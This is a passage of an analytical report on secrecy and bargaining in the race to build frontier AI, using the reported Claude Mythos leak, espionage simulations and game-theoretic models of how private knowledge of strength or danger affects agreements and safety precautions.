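On 26 March 2026, the magazine Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve them. The company's publishing system made files public by default (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*). Most were of little interest, such as old banners and logos, but one was a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos.

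The draft said that Anthropic had finished training the model and called it the company's most powerful yet. It claimed "dramatically higher" scores than Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model, in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. In cybersecurity it put Mythos far ahead of any other AI model. It also described a cautious release, starting with a small group of customers who would use the model to strengthen their defences. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the draft called the model very expensive to run, and a second version differed only in replacing the name Mythos with Capybara everywhere except the subtitle.

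Anthropic confirmed part of this. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the company was testing a general-purpose model with early customers, and that it considered the model a "step change" and the most capable it had built. The spokesperson claimed "meaningful advances" in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity, but the quoted statements don't repeat the draft's claim to be far ahead of everyone else in cybersecurity. Anthropic described the files as early drafts.

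By the end of the day, a rival knew that Anthropic had a model well above its public ones, and roughly where its strengths lay. The draft also described the model as larger than the Opus models, but the news reports didn't include its size, test scores showing how large the advance was, or how Anthropic had trained it. Anthropic gave no release date. Anthropic didn't fully know the model's risks either, and said in the draft that it wanted to understand them beyond what its own testing could show.

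The claim that Mythos was far ahead of every other model also needs care, because Anthropic could compare it only with models it could examine, and it could see OpenAI's work in progress only from outside. OpenAI had reportedly finished the first stage of training a model codenamed Spud, and its chief executive was promising staff a large jump in ability.

Investors believed the story. On 27 March, an index fund of cybersecurity companies fell 4.5% and shares in the security firm Tenable fell 9%, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's 'Claude Mythos'*. Investors had some reason to believe it, because early customers were already using the model and would soon find out if Anthropic had exaggerated. Without such a check, a claim to have a formidable secret model proves little, as Fearon's argument about unverified announcements implies. The leaked drafts were weaker evidence than they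 may have looked, because they were advertising that Anthropic had not yet published. From the leak, rivals mostly learned early what the company meant to tell them later. Internal test records would have been far more informative.

A few days later, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Competitors could study how a successful product was built, but they couldn't learn how to train the model from the code of a tool built around it.

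### Spying

If a spy stole a trained model for a rival, the rival could run its own tests on it. The leader would then lose its private information about what the model can do, and much of its lead. Stealing only the test results would help the rival almost as much in a negotiation, but would not make it any stronger.

Governments and companies rarely publish their successes at inferring what rivals are doing, so much of what can be said about it comes from simulations. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game. In the game's standard form, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, all the teams commit to their moves without seeing the others' moves. A team may also keep its research secret, in which case only the person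 running the game learns the result.

Players who couldn't see their rivals' research tried to steal it. Theft of trained models or secret methods was among the most common events in the games, and the success of a secret project often depended on whether hackers or defenders won. Governments also used older methods, such as bribing a company's employees. Most games involved deception. In one, a company agreed by treaty not to advance AI until safety research was complete, but continued in secret.

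These games are weak evidence about how often real spies succeed. The three people who drew the lessons had designed the game, run it and judged the outcomes, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many of the players already worked on AI or its governance, or were training to. The game also has a fixed "technology tree" of possible advances, so there is always something for a research team to find, whereas real developers can't be sure of that. The games do show that people with some knowledge of the field don't just wait for announcements when they can't see what the other side has.

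Spying that reduces a rival's uncertainty may increase the leader's. A rival that has stolen the leader's test results will hide the theft, so the leader won't know how much the rival knows and might bluff about results the rival has already seen. The same could have happened with the Mythos drafts. Anyone who found them before Fortune did would have known about the model while Anthropic still thought it was a secret.

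### What silence tells a rival

Much of the time, a rival has no leak or spy to learn from, and the leader says nothing. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the leader's latest experiment produced a strong result. A leader with a strong result would announce it within six months half the time, and a leader without one would have nothing to announce. After six months of silence, the rival should lower its estimate from 40% to 25%.

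There are two ways this could have happened. The leader may be strong and have kept quiet, which had a probability of 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. Or it may be weak, which had a probability of 0.60. The chance that the leader is strong is now

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60) = 0.20 / 0.80 = 25%.

The rival has reasoned correctly, and over many such cases its estimates would be right on average. But if this leader is strong, its silence has led the rival to underestimate it more than at the start, while the leader knows how strong it is.

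The more often a strong leader would announce its progress, the more the rival should read into silence. Let *q* be the rival's starting probability that the leader is strong and *a* the chance that a strong leader announces. After silence, the probability of a strong leader is *q*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *qa*). If a strong leader would announce 90% of the time, silence lowers an estimate of 40% to about 6%. If it would announce only 10% of the time, the estimate falls only to 37.5%. The rival has to guess *a*, and if companies now keep more to themselves, a guess based on the years when they released nearly everything they built will be too high.

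Silence can even be a sign of strength. A company with a modest new model usually wants to sell it, whereas the example assumes that a weak leader has nothing to announce. Suppose instead that a weak leader would release its model within six months 80% of the time, while a strong one would still do so only 50% of the time because it is more worried about misuse. The probability that the leader is strong and silent is then 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, and the probability that it is weak and silent is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12, so silence raises the chance that the leader is strong from 40% to 62.5%. Such caution is plausible, since Anthropic said that it was being deliberate about how it released Mythos because of the model's capabilities.

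*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) examines when a company would choose to keep a success quiet. In its model, two companies need an intermediate invention before they can develop a final product, and neither knows whether the invention is possible. A company that discloses the invention collects a reward but lets its competitor use it. In an earlier model by Choi, each company sees immediately when the other succeeds and is encouraged, because the success suggests that the problem is easy. Song and Zhao let companies hide their successes, so a competitor may never get that encouragement.

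In the model, companies disclose an early success, withhold a later one, and give up if none comes. An early success is worth disclosing for the immediate gain. A company that succeeds late keeps quiet because its competitor, having seen no progress from either side, may soon give up.

During the early phase, silence means failure, so each company learns as much from its competitor's silence as from its own lack of progress. If the starting probability that the invention is possible is *α*, and *H* is the rate at which a company would succeed if it is, then after a time *t* without news the probability has fallen to

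*αe*^(−2*Ht*) / (*αe*^(−2*Ht*) + 1 − *α*).

The 2 is there because two companies have failed. With *α* at 40% and *H* at 0.1 a month, five months without news from either company lower the estimate to about 20%. A company that knew only of its own failure would still estimate 29%. In the later phase, silence means only that the competitor has not finished the whole project, so it is a weaker sign of failure.

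One important difference is that the leading AI companies do not seem close to giving up. But the model also predicts disclosure only if the reward for the intermediate invention, multiplied by its success rate *H*, exceeds the reward for the final product multiplied by the success rate of that stage. Revenue from selling an AI model can meet this condition as long as the final prize is of ordinary size. A company that expects the winner of the race to dominate the world economy may decide that today's revenue does not justify helping a competitor. If such a company never announces its successes, *a* is zero, and after six months of silence the rival still puts the chance of a strong result at 40%.

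## How one side's knowledge can remove an agreement that both would have signed

The fourth premise is that a difference in knowledge can prevent an agreement that both sides would have signed when they were equally ignorant. The numerical example below, which is original to this report, shows how. Its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of anyone's real chances.

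A leader and a rival compete for a prize worth 100, and racing costs each of them 10. The leader has run an experiment. If it succeeded, the leader is strong and would win a race with probability 0.8. If it failed, the leader is weak and would win with probability 0.4. Both sides initially believed the experiment had a 40% chance of success.

Each side cares only about its average payoff. Either can race if it dislikes the terms, and both keep any agreement they sign. A side accepts an offer that leaves it exactly as well off as racing. A "share" means the leader's share, and the rival gets the rest. The chance that the leader is strong is the same in every version of the example, and only what the two sides know differs.

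### The same race with three states of knowledge

Suppose that nobody has seen the result of the experiment. The leader's average chance of winning is

0.40 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.56.

Racing is then worth 56 − 10 = 46 to the leader and 44 − 10 = 34 to the rival. Both sides would accept any agreement that gives the leader a share from 46 to 66.

Now suppose that only the leader has seen the result. If it is strong, racing is worth 80 − 10 = 70 to the leader, so it will not accept less than 70. The rival still puts the leader's chance of winning at the average, 0.56, and will concede at most 66. No single share is acceptable to both sides, although their limits are only 4 apart.

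A weak leader would accept 66, because racing is worth only 30 to it. But only a weak leader would accept 66, and a rival that knew it was dealing with a weak leader would concede no more than 50. Buyers of used cars have the same problem, because the owners of good cars won't sell at an average price.

What happens next depends on who makes the offer. Let the rival make one final offer. It has two sensible choices:

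- The *safe offer* is 70, which even a strong leader would accept. The rival keeps 30, which is less than the 34 it would expect from racing.
- The *low offer* is 30, which only a weak leader would accept. The rival keeps 70 if the leader is weak. If the leader is strong, the rival has to race and expects 20 − 10 = 10.

The low offer is therefore worth 0.60 × 70 + 0.40 × 10 = 46 to the rival, making it the better choice by a wide margin. An offer between 30 and 70 would give a weak leader more than it needs without satisfying a strong one. So the rival offers 30 and accepts a 40% chance of a race. Fearon describes the same trade-off for a state deciding how much territory to seize. The state gains more from a larger seizure if the other side gives in, but a larger seizure also makes war more likely.

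The rival loses 8 on average because only the leader has seen the result. If nobody had seen it, the rival would have offered 46 and kept 54. The leader gains nothing on average, because it gets 70 when strong and 30 when weak, which still averages 46. The rival's loss equals the 40% chance of a race multiplied by the 20 that a race wastes.

Finally, suppose that both sides have seen the result. If the leader is strong, both would accept any share from 70 to 90, and if it is weak, any share from 30 to 50. Each range is as wide as the original one, so a strong leader doesn't prevent agreement unless the rival can't tell whether the leader is strong.

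### When a share that everyone accepts exists

The general condition is short. Let *p*ₛ be a strong leader's chance of winning and *m* the average chance, and let *a* and *b* be the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize. A strong leader accepts a share *x* only if *x* is at least *p*ₛ − *a*. A rival that has learned nothing accepts only if *x* is at most *m* + *b*. Some share satisfies both if and only if

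*p*ₛ − *m* ≤ *a* + *b*.

The condition is that a strong leader's chance of winning exceeds the average by no more than the combined costs of the race, as a share of the prize. Here the excess is 0.80 − 0.56 = 0.24 and the combined costs are 0.20, so the condition fails. It would just hold if racing cost each side 12 instead of 10.

The left-hand side can be split further. If *q* is the prior probability that the leader is strong and *p*_w is a weak leader's chance of winning, then

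*p*ₛ − *m* = (1 − *q*)(*p*ₛ − *p*_w).

So the secret does more damage when the result matters more to the outcome of the race and when success would have been more surprising. If both sides had thought success at least 50% likely, the excess would have been at most 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and some share would still have been acceptable to both. A rival that already expects the leader to have succeeded is easier to settle with because it will concede more. The six months of silence made the rival more hopeful, lowering its estimate of success from 40% to 25%. The leader's average chance of winning is then 0.50, and the rival will concede at most 60. A strong leader still needs 70, so the gap has grown from 4 to 10.

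### When the experiment is imperfect

Real tests are less decisive than this one. Suppose the experiment gives the right answer 75% of the time, whether the leader is strong or weak. The leader gets a good result with probability 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.45. After a good result, the chance that it is strong is 0.30 / 0.45, or two-thirds, so its chance of winning is 0.667 and it needs 56.7 to settle. After a bad result, its chance of winning is 0.473 and it needs 37.3.

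Everyone would now accept a share for the leader of anywhere from 56.7 to 66, but the rival risks a low offer of 37.3 because its average payoff is higher. The safe offer of 56.7 would leave the rival with 43.3. The low offer leaves it with 62.7 if the leader has had a bad result, and with an expected 23.3 from racing if the leader has had a good one, for an average of 45.0.

At 70% accuracy the order reverses, and the rival makes the safe offer. The table gives the rival's average payoff from each offer and the chance of a race if the rival makes the offer with the higher payoff.

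| Accuracy of the experiment | Leader needs after a good result | Shares that everyone accepts | Safe offer is worth | Low offer is worth | Chance of a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 46.0 | 46.0 to 66 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 0% |
| 70% | 54.3 | 54.3 to 66 | 45.7 | 44.8 | 0% |
| 75% | 56.7 | 56.7 to 66 | 43.3 | 45.0 | 45% |
| 90% | 64.3 | 64.3 to 66 | 35.7 | 45.6 | 42% |
| 95% | 67.1 | none | 32.9 | 45.8 | 41% |
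| 100% | 70.0 | none | 30.0 | 46.0 | 40% |

The rival switches to the low offer when the test is about 72% accurate, and the last common share disappears at about 93%. Between those two points, an agreement is still possible, but a rival that makes the offer won't propose it because it expects to do better by taking a chance on the low offer. So private knowledge, strictly speaking, removes the agreement only when the test is more than about 93% accurate.

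As the test improves, the risk of a race jumps from zero to about 46% at the switching point and then falls slowly to 40%. A mediocre test carries more risk than an accurate one because it sometimes gives a weak leader a good result, and the leader then thinks better of its chances and refuses the low offer. The model by Gibilisco and colleagues has a similar peak, with war most likely when testing is moderately expensive, though for a different reason.

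A leader that only responds to offers does best with a moderately accurate test. At 70% accuracy it gets 54.3 whatever the test result, compared with an average of 46 when it knows nothing or everything. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about governments and rebels. In that model, the government proposes how to divide resources and loses from any increase in military uncertainty, while rebels who can only threaten violence gain from it, even if no war breaks out. If AI developers resemble the rebels, they have a reason to keep rivals uncertain even if they don't want a race.

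### What the theorems add

Two theorems are relevant to the possible objection that the agreement fails only because the offer is take-it-or-leave-it, and that cleverer negotiators could still reach one.

The older one is about trade. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a seller with one object and a potential buyer, each of whom privately knows what the object is worth to them. The ranges of their possible valuations overlap, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not, and every value in each range has some probability. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can then guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider subsidises the deal or one party takes part at an expected loss.

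If the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's is at least $25 higher. That captures about 84% of the possible gains. Securing all of them would require an outsider to contribute about $17 on average.

The theorem has limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that an object's worth to someone doesn't depend on how much money they have. They find that efficient trade is then possible if the parties' preferences don't respond too strongly to their private information.

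Agreement ought to be easier in the race than in this kind of trade. Some sales are not worth making, but a settlement is always better than a costly race, and both sides know it. If the leader's secret affected only its own payoff, a fixed share could satisfy both sides whatever the secret was. But the leader's strength also determines what the rival would get from racing. When the leader needs 70, the rival would concede up to 90 if it knew how strong the leader was, but it doesn't know, so it will concede no more than 66.

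Fey and Ramsay prove a theorem for this situation in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2010; journal version 2011). Their historical example is the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Nobody doubted that Israel would defend itself, but Egypt and Syria didn't know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

Their method covers all bargaining procedures at once, including rounds of offers, private messages and arbitration. Any result a procedure achieves can also be achieved by a simpler one, in which each side confidentially reports its secret to a mediator and has no reason to lie (economists call this the revelation principle). So to show that no procedure can guarantee peace, they only need to show that no procedure of this simpler kind can.

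If there is never a race in the example, a strong leader and a weak one must get the same share on average, because otherwise the one that got less would report whatever the other reports. This common share must be at least 70, because a strong leader can always race instead. But the rival can always race too, so the share can't average more than 66. No share meets both conditions, so the mediator can't propose an agreement that always avoids a race.

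Fey and Ramsay's general threshold is the average estimate that the strongest version of one side makes of its own chance of winning, minus the average estimate that the strongest version of its opponent makes of that same chance. If the combined costs are below the threshold, every procedure leaves some chance of war. Otherwise, at least one procedure avoids war entirely. When only the leader has a secret, the threshold is *p*ₛ − *m*, which gives the condition derived above. Fey and Ramsay assume a continuous range of strengths, but the three steps also work with two.

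According to Slantchev and Tarar, Fey and Ramsay had argued elsewhere that many models of this kind produce war only because their rules give the players no way to avoid it. The theorem avoids this problem because it holds under any rules that let either side reject a settlement and resort to force. That condition fits AI well, since a developer can keep building without its competitor's consent.

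Domestic pressure doesn't make the agreement possible either. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) models leaders whose public may punish them for how they handle a crisis. Whatever form those punishments take, a procedure that always avoids war must still give strong and weak leaders the same payoff. Hammond and colleagues, writing about bargaining between AI agents, note that more capable AI may not solve these failures to agree by default, because they come from the parties' incentives.

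In Fey and Ramsay's model, a third party can make a peaceful settlement possible by paying the difference between the threshold and the combined costs. In the example, that is 0.24 − 0.20, or 4% of the prize, and the leader would receive 70 and the rival 34. The payment is modest if the prize is an ordinary market, but it is hard to imagine anyone making it if the prize is dominance of the world economy. The rival would also have to give up the right to make its own offer, because making the low offer is worth 46 to it, more than the 34 it would receive from the settlement.

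### If the leader makes the offer

Letting the leader make the offer helps the two sides agree, and it can help a great deal when the test is imperfect. At 75% accuracy, the leader can demand 66 whatever its test result. The rival learns nothing from the demand and accepts it, so there is no race. The two sides failed to agree in the table's 75% row because the rival had the power to make the offer.

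With a perfect test, this no longer works, because a strong leader won't settle for 66. In one equilibrium, a weak leader demands 50, the most the rival would concede if it knew the leader was weak, and gets it. A strong leader demands 90, and the rival agrees one time in three. The rival treats any other demand above 50 as a bluff and refuses it.

The rival has to refuse 90 most of the time, or weak leaders would demand it too. Here it accepts one time in three. A weak leader that asked for 90 would get 30 from a race whenever it was refused, so it would average ⅓ × 90 + ⅔ × 30 = 50, which is no better than what it gets by asking for 50. These refusals lead to a race two times in three when the leader is strong, or about 27% of the time overall, compared with 40% when the rival makes the offer.

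In this equilibrium, the leader is worse off because of what it knows. It averages 60.7, whereas a leader that had never looked at the result could have demanded 66 and been sure of getting it. The rival ends up with 34 in both cases. The loss from private information falls on whoever makes the offer, because that side has to deal with the other's reaction.

The leader might therefore wish it had not run the test, but it can't easily convince the rival that it hasn't. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs games in which an AI that knows a secret leaves one player worse off than if there were no AI. It relates the result to Thomas Schelling's point that information can have negative value in strategic interactions. In those games, a commitment beforehand to say nothing informative would prevent the harm. Without that commitment, the AI's silence isn't credible,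 because it has a reason to speak once it knows the secret.

A trusted mediator could do better than either party's final offer. How much better follows from a short calculation. Let π be the chance that the mediator declares the talks a failure when the leader reports that it is strong. A strong leader must average at least 70. A weak leader that told the same lie would average 40π less than a strong one, because it does 40 worse in a race. To keep it honest, the mediator must give it at least 70 − 40π. The races themselves waste 0.40 × π × 20 = 8π. What remains for the rival is

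100 − 8π − 0.40 × 70 − 0.60 × (70 − 40π) = 30 + 16π.

The rival needs 34, so π must be at least one-quarter. Even the best possible procedure therefore leads to a race in 10% of cases (0.40 × 0.25).

The mediator can reach this figure by sometimes giving a weak leader 70 too. When it hears that the leader is strong, it proposes 70 three times in four and otherwise ends the talks. When it hears that the leader is weak, it proposes 70 half the time and 50 the other half. A rival that sees a proposal of 70 then considers the leader equally likely to be strong or weak, and is barely willing to accept.

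The difference between 10% and 40% is large enough that the choice of procedure matters. But the mediator has to be willing to let the talks fail only because a leader claimed to be strong, even when it knows that a settlement would suit both sides, and few diplomats would do that.

### If the parties keep talking

A rival that makes many offers might hope to learn from the leader's refusals. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* finds that behaviour in negotiations can be very revealing, and that fighting also reduces uncertainty, though what happens on the battlefield is noisy evidence. But a weak leader can refuse offers too, so a refusal doesn't prove that the leader is strong.

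Suppose the first talks fail, each side spends 5 on racing, and they meet again before the race is decided. Finishing the race would now cost a strong leader only 5 more, so it needs 80 − 5 = 75 to settle. If the rival offers 75, a weak leader that has waited will accept too, and will be left with 70 after subtracting the 5 it has already spent. A weak leader that expected this would have rejected anything below 70 at the start. The rival therefore can't use delay to tell strong leaders from weak ones, because waiting costs both the same amount.

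The possibility that somebody wins before the talks resume can separate strong leaders from weak ones, since a weak leader is more likely to lose. Bargaining over time can therefore reveal information, but it carries a real chance that the race will end before there is an agreement. Fey and Ramsay find that their main results still hold when fighting can be indecisive and the parties negotiate again afterwards.

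Repeated talks also create a problem that doesn't arise with a single offer. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) models a government that makes offers to a rebel group and can't promise not to lower them later. A group that accepts a modest offer shows that it is weak, and the government can then offer it less. Fearon calls this a ratchet effect, and it can prevent the government from using offers to sort weak rebels from strong ones.

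In the example, a rival might offer a share of 40 to tempt a weak leader. But if the rival can reopen the agreement, it will cut the share to 30 once the leader accepts, so a weak leader has a reason to hold out as strong leaders do. AI agreements would be vulnerable to this problem because the technology changes so fast that any limit on development would need regular revision. A clause that kept past concessions out of future reviews would help if both sides believed it.

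### If both sides have secrets

Rivals run experiments too, so they also have secrets. In Fey and Ramsay's model, the two sides' secrets add to each other as obstacles to agreement, even when each side is as much in the dark as the other.

Suppose that the rival has a secret project of its own, equally likely to have gone well or badly. Success lowers the leader's chance of winning by 0.1, whether the leader is strong or weak, and failure raises it by 0.1, so the overall average is still 0.56. A strong leader can't see the rival's project, so it still estimates its own chance at 0.8 and needs 70. A rival whose project went well puts the leader's average chance at 0.46 and will concede at most 56. The gap between what the leader needs and what the rival will concede has grown from 4 to 14, and the combined costs would have to reach 34 for any procedure to rule out a race.

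This calculation assumes that the two secrets are independent, as Fey and Ramsay's theorem does. But two AI developers may well be testing versions of the same idea, in which case one's success makes the other's more likely. A leader with a good result should then suspect that its rival has one too, and be less confident than in the example. A mediator could also compare the two reports and sometimes catch a lie. The result for two-sided secrets is therefore weaker for laboratories that use similar methods than for those that use different ones.

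### If a race would be ruinous

The cost of the race may be the example's most doubtful number. A cost of 10 on a prize of 100 covers duplicated data centres and wasted effort, but not a war or an AI system that nobody can control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of agreements enforced through features built into AI chips, assumes that an uncoordinated race carries a significant risk of catastrophe for both sides. In its model, an agreement is more stable the more it reduces that risk.

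A small risk of this kind is enough to restore a common share. Suppose that each side loses the usual 10 by racing, and that racing also brings a 2% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses another 100. The expected loss from a race is now 12 each, or 24 together, and the condition just holds. Anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe well above 2% should conclude that agreement is still possible in the example, despite the secret.

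Even when such an agreement exists, the parties may not reach it. If the rival makes a single final offer, it prefers the safe offer, which even a strong leader would accept, only when the combined costs are at least 60. At a cost of 30 each, the safe offer is 50 and leaves the rival with 50. The low offer is 10. It leaves the rival with 90 if the leader is weak and accepts, and with 20 − 30 = −10 if the leader is strong and refuses, so the rival's expected payoff is again 50. A cost of 30 each corresponds to a 20% chance of the catastrophe. When that chance is between 2% and 20%, an agreement exists, but the rival still makes the low offer.

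Fey and Ramsay find the same kind of gap in a model by the political scientist William Reed, in which an uninformed state makes an offer to an informed one. If the informed state's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, some bargaining procedure can guarantee peace once the combined costs of war reach 20% of the prize. In Reed's procedure, an offer that the informed state would accept whatever its chance of winning is an equilibrium only once those costs reach 40%.

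The parties may also value the prize more as the danger grows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states are unlikely to go to war to stop a rival's AI programme, partly because policymakers are likely to dismiss the threat as science fiction. But it adds that states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. If a state values preventing that advantage at 1,000 instead of 100, the same catastrophe counts for a tenth as much relative to it.

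Recent models of AI agreements don't settle the matter because they mostly leave out this kind of private information. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when self-interest would lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. It treats the harm from an unaligned system as a fixed, objective quantity and suggests uncertainty about the size of each side's lead as an extension. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses agreements to restrain AI development. It assumes that research findings are public and truthful, but acknowledges that false findings and private monitoring could make agreement harder.

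The argument from ruinous costs also holds only if both sides believe in those costs. A rival that thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% will not concede 70, no matter how sure the leader is that the chance is 20%.

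## Secret knowledge of strength and secret knowledge of danger

A strong leader that privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% would accept a share of 50 instead of 70, because it now expects to lose 30 by racing instead of 10. A rival that puts the chance at 1% would concede up to 67, so any share from 50 to 67 would suit both, even though they disagree about the danger. Secret knowledge of its strength makes a leader ask for more, while secret knowledge of danger makes it willing to take less, at least if the leader itself would suffer in the catastrophe.

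But a leader that is frightened by its own system will usually want a share and also want its rivals to slow down, because their next systems may be no safer. A leader that only wants to keep its lead would ask for the same thing, and rivals can't tell which kind of leader is asking. If a leader discloses strength instead, rivals who believe it may race harder.

### When rivals learn how strong the leader is

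In the bargaining example, an agreement became possible again once the rival could see the leader's result. If the two sides still fail to agree, they keep racing with better information about each other. In two related models, neither of which includes bargaining, this can make the race more dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's system works. The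 number *e* measures enmity between teams, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

For two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | Top of the capability range *μ* | Nobody knows either capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

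In every row, ignorance is the safest condition. A weak team that doesn't know its own capability has no special reason to gamble. Once it knows it is weak, it cuts corners on safety because it has little hope of winning otherwise. In the first row, a team with a capability of 0.5 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.25, while a team at the top of the range takes every precaution.

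When both teams know everything, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it took any more care, the other team could overtake it by dropping its own precautions. At that safety level, the leader's system has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, and the chance is higher if the teams are closer. Halving the enmity lets the leader be twice as careful with the same lead, which is why full knowledge is safer than secrecy in the last row.

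In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI developers were close to complete ignorance. Developers knew what resources they had, but not how hard the problem was or which methods would work. The claim starts from roughly this state of shared uncertainty. In their model, teams that learn their own strength make a disaster more likely, even without negotiation. Building frontier AI may therefore make the race more dangerous as well as harder to end. The model fits the claim imperfectly because every team in it learns its own strength, whereas the claim concerns a leader that has run an experiment and a rival that hasn't.

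The model also assumes that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of this set-up but leave room for luck. Two states compete, and *kᵢ* is state *i*'s capability minus its safety level. State *i* then wins with probability

exp(*mkᵢ*) / (exp(*mkᵢ*) + exp(*mkⱼ*)).

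The number *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time when *m* is 5, 73% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. A state learning its own capability still never makes the race safer. Whether learning each other's capabilities helps depends on *m*, because states that find they are close compete harder, while those that find they are far apart compete less. When the gap is large, the weaker state has little to gain by cutting corners and the stronger one has little need to.

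Secrecy is safer in a very decisive race between bitter rivals, because close contests do the greater harm there. If capabilities are secret, the dangerous winner is a weak state, which can win only when its opponent is weak too. If capabilities are public, the race is dangerous whenever the two states are close in capability, which happens more often. When the race is less decisive, openness is safer. A weak state that doesn't know how far behind it is keeps gambling, and with some luck it may win. As luck matters more, states that know each other's capabilities become more careful much faster than states that don't, even when they are evenly matched.

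In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, publicity lowers the risk unless *m* is above about 6. At that value, capability is already a very good guide to who will win. The average gap between two capabilities in the plotted range is 0.48, and a state with that lead would win about 95% of the time if both states were equally careful.

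Both effects have historical examples. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress on satellites and was in no hurry to launch its own. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States made its programme a priority and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear programme, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without prompting its rivals to race. Secrecy did more harm with long-range missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The Americans built quickly in response. In 1961, when they had 40 missiles, they discovered that the Soviet Union had four.

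These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, and the missile race fits it rather badly. The United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it had learned that it was ahead. In the model, that discovery should have led it to slow down. The atomic bomb is a clearer example of ignorance driving a race. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

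Whether ending the leader's secrecy lowers the risk from AI depends on how decisive the race is. The comparison between Grok 4 and GPT-5 suggests that resources are a poor guide to results. But if AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors, a small lead may be enough to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race for the atomic bomb also became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their main results on fission. By 1942, the Americans could accurately forecast how long a bomb would take, and they began to put speed ahead of safety. If AI follows the same course, revealing the leader's strength to rivals will become more dangerous as the race goes on.

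The danger is also greater if the loser's system can cause a disaster, as a losing company's AI could. Each state's precautions slow only that state, but its opponent then shares more of the benefit. However, a more dangerous race also gives both sides a stronger reason to settle, which the models leave out. Disclosure is most useful if the parties are already negotiating when it happens.

### Why a warning proves little

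Suppose the leader has found out whether its system is dangerous and the rival has not. If the rival slows down, a leader with a safe system gains 15, because it keeps its lead for longer. A leader with a dangerous system gains 40, because it also gets time to fix the system, and the rival is less likely to build something equally dangerous. The leader will therefore call for a slowdown whether or not its system is dangerous, so a rival that put the chance of danger at 30% before the call should still put it at 30% afterwards.

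The leader can make its call more credible by pausing first. Suppose that either kind of leader loses 25 by pausing, and that the rival will slow down if it is convinced. The leader with the dangerous system comes out 15 ahead, while the one with the safe system would end up 10 behind. Only a leader with a dangerous system would therefore pause, so the rival can believe the warning. The same is true for any loss between 15 and 40. If the loss were less than 15, both kinds of leader would pause, and the pause would be no more convincing than the call alone. If it were more than 40, neither would pause.

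These limits assume that the rival is sure to respond. If even a convinced rival has only a 50% chance of slowing down, the expected gains fall to 7.5 and 20. No leader would then give up 25 to pause, however dangerous its system. A leader's refusal to pause is therefore weak evidence that its system is safe, because the leader may expect nobody to follow.

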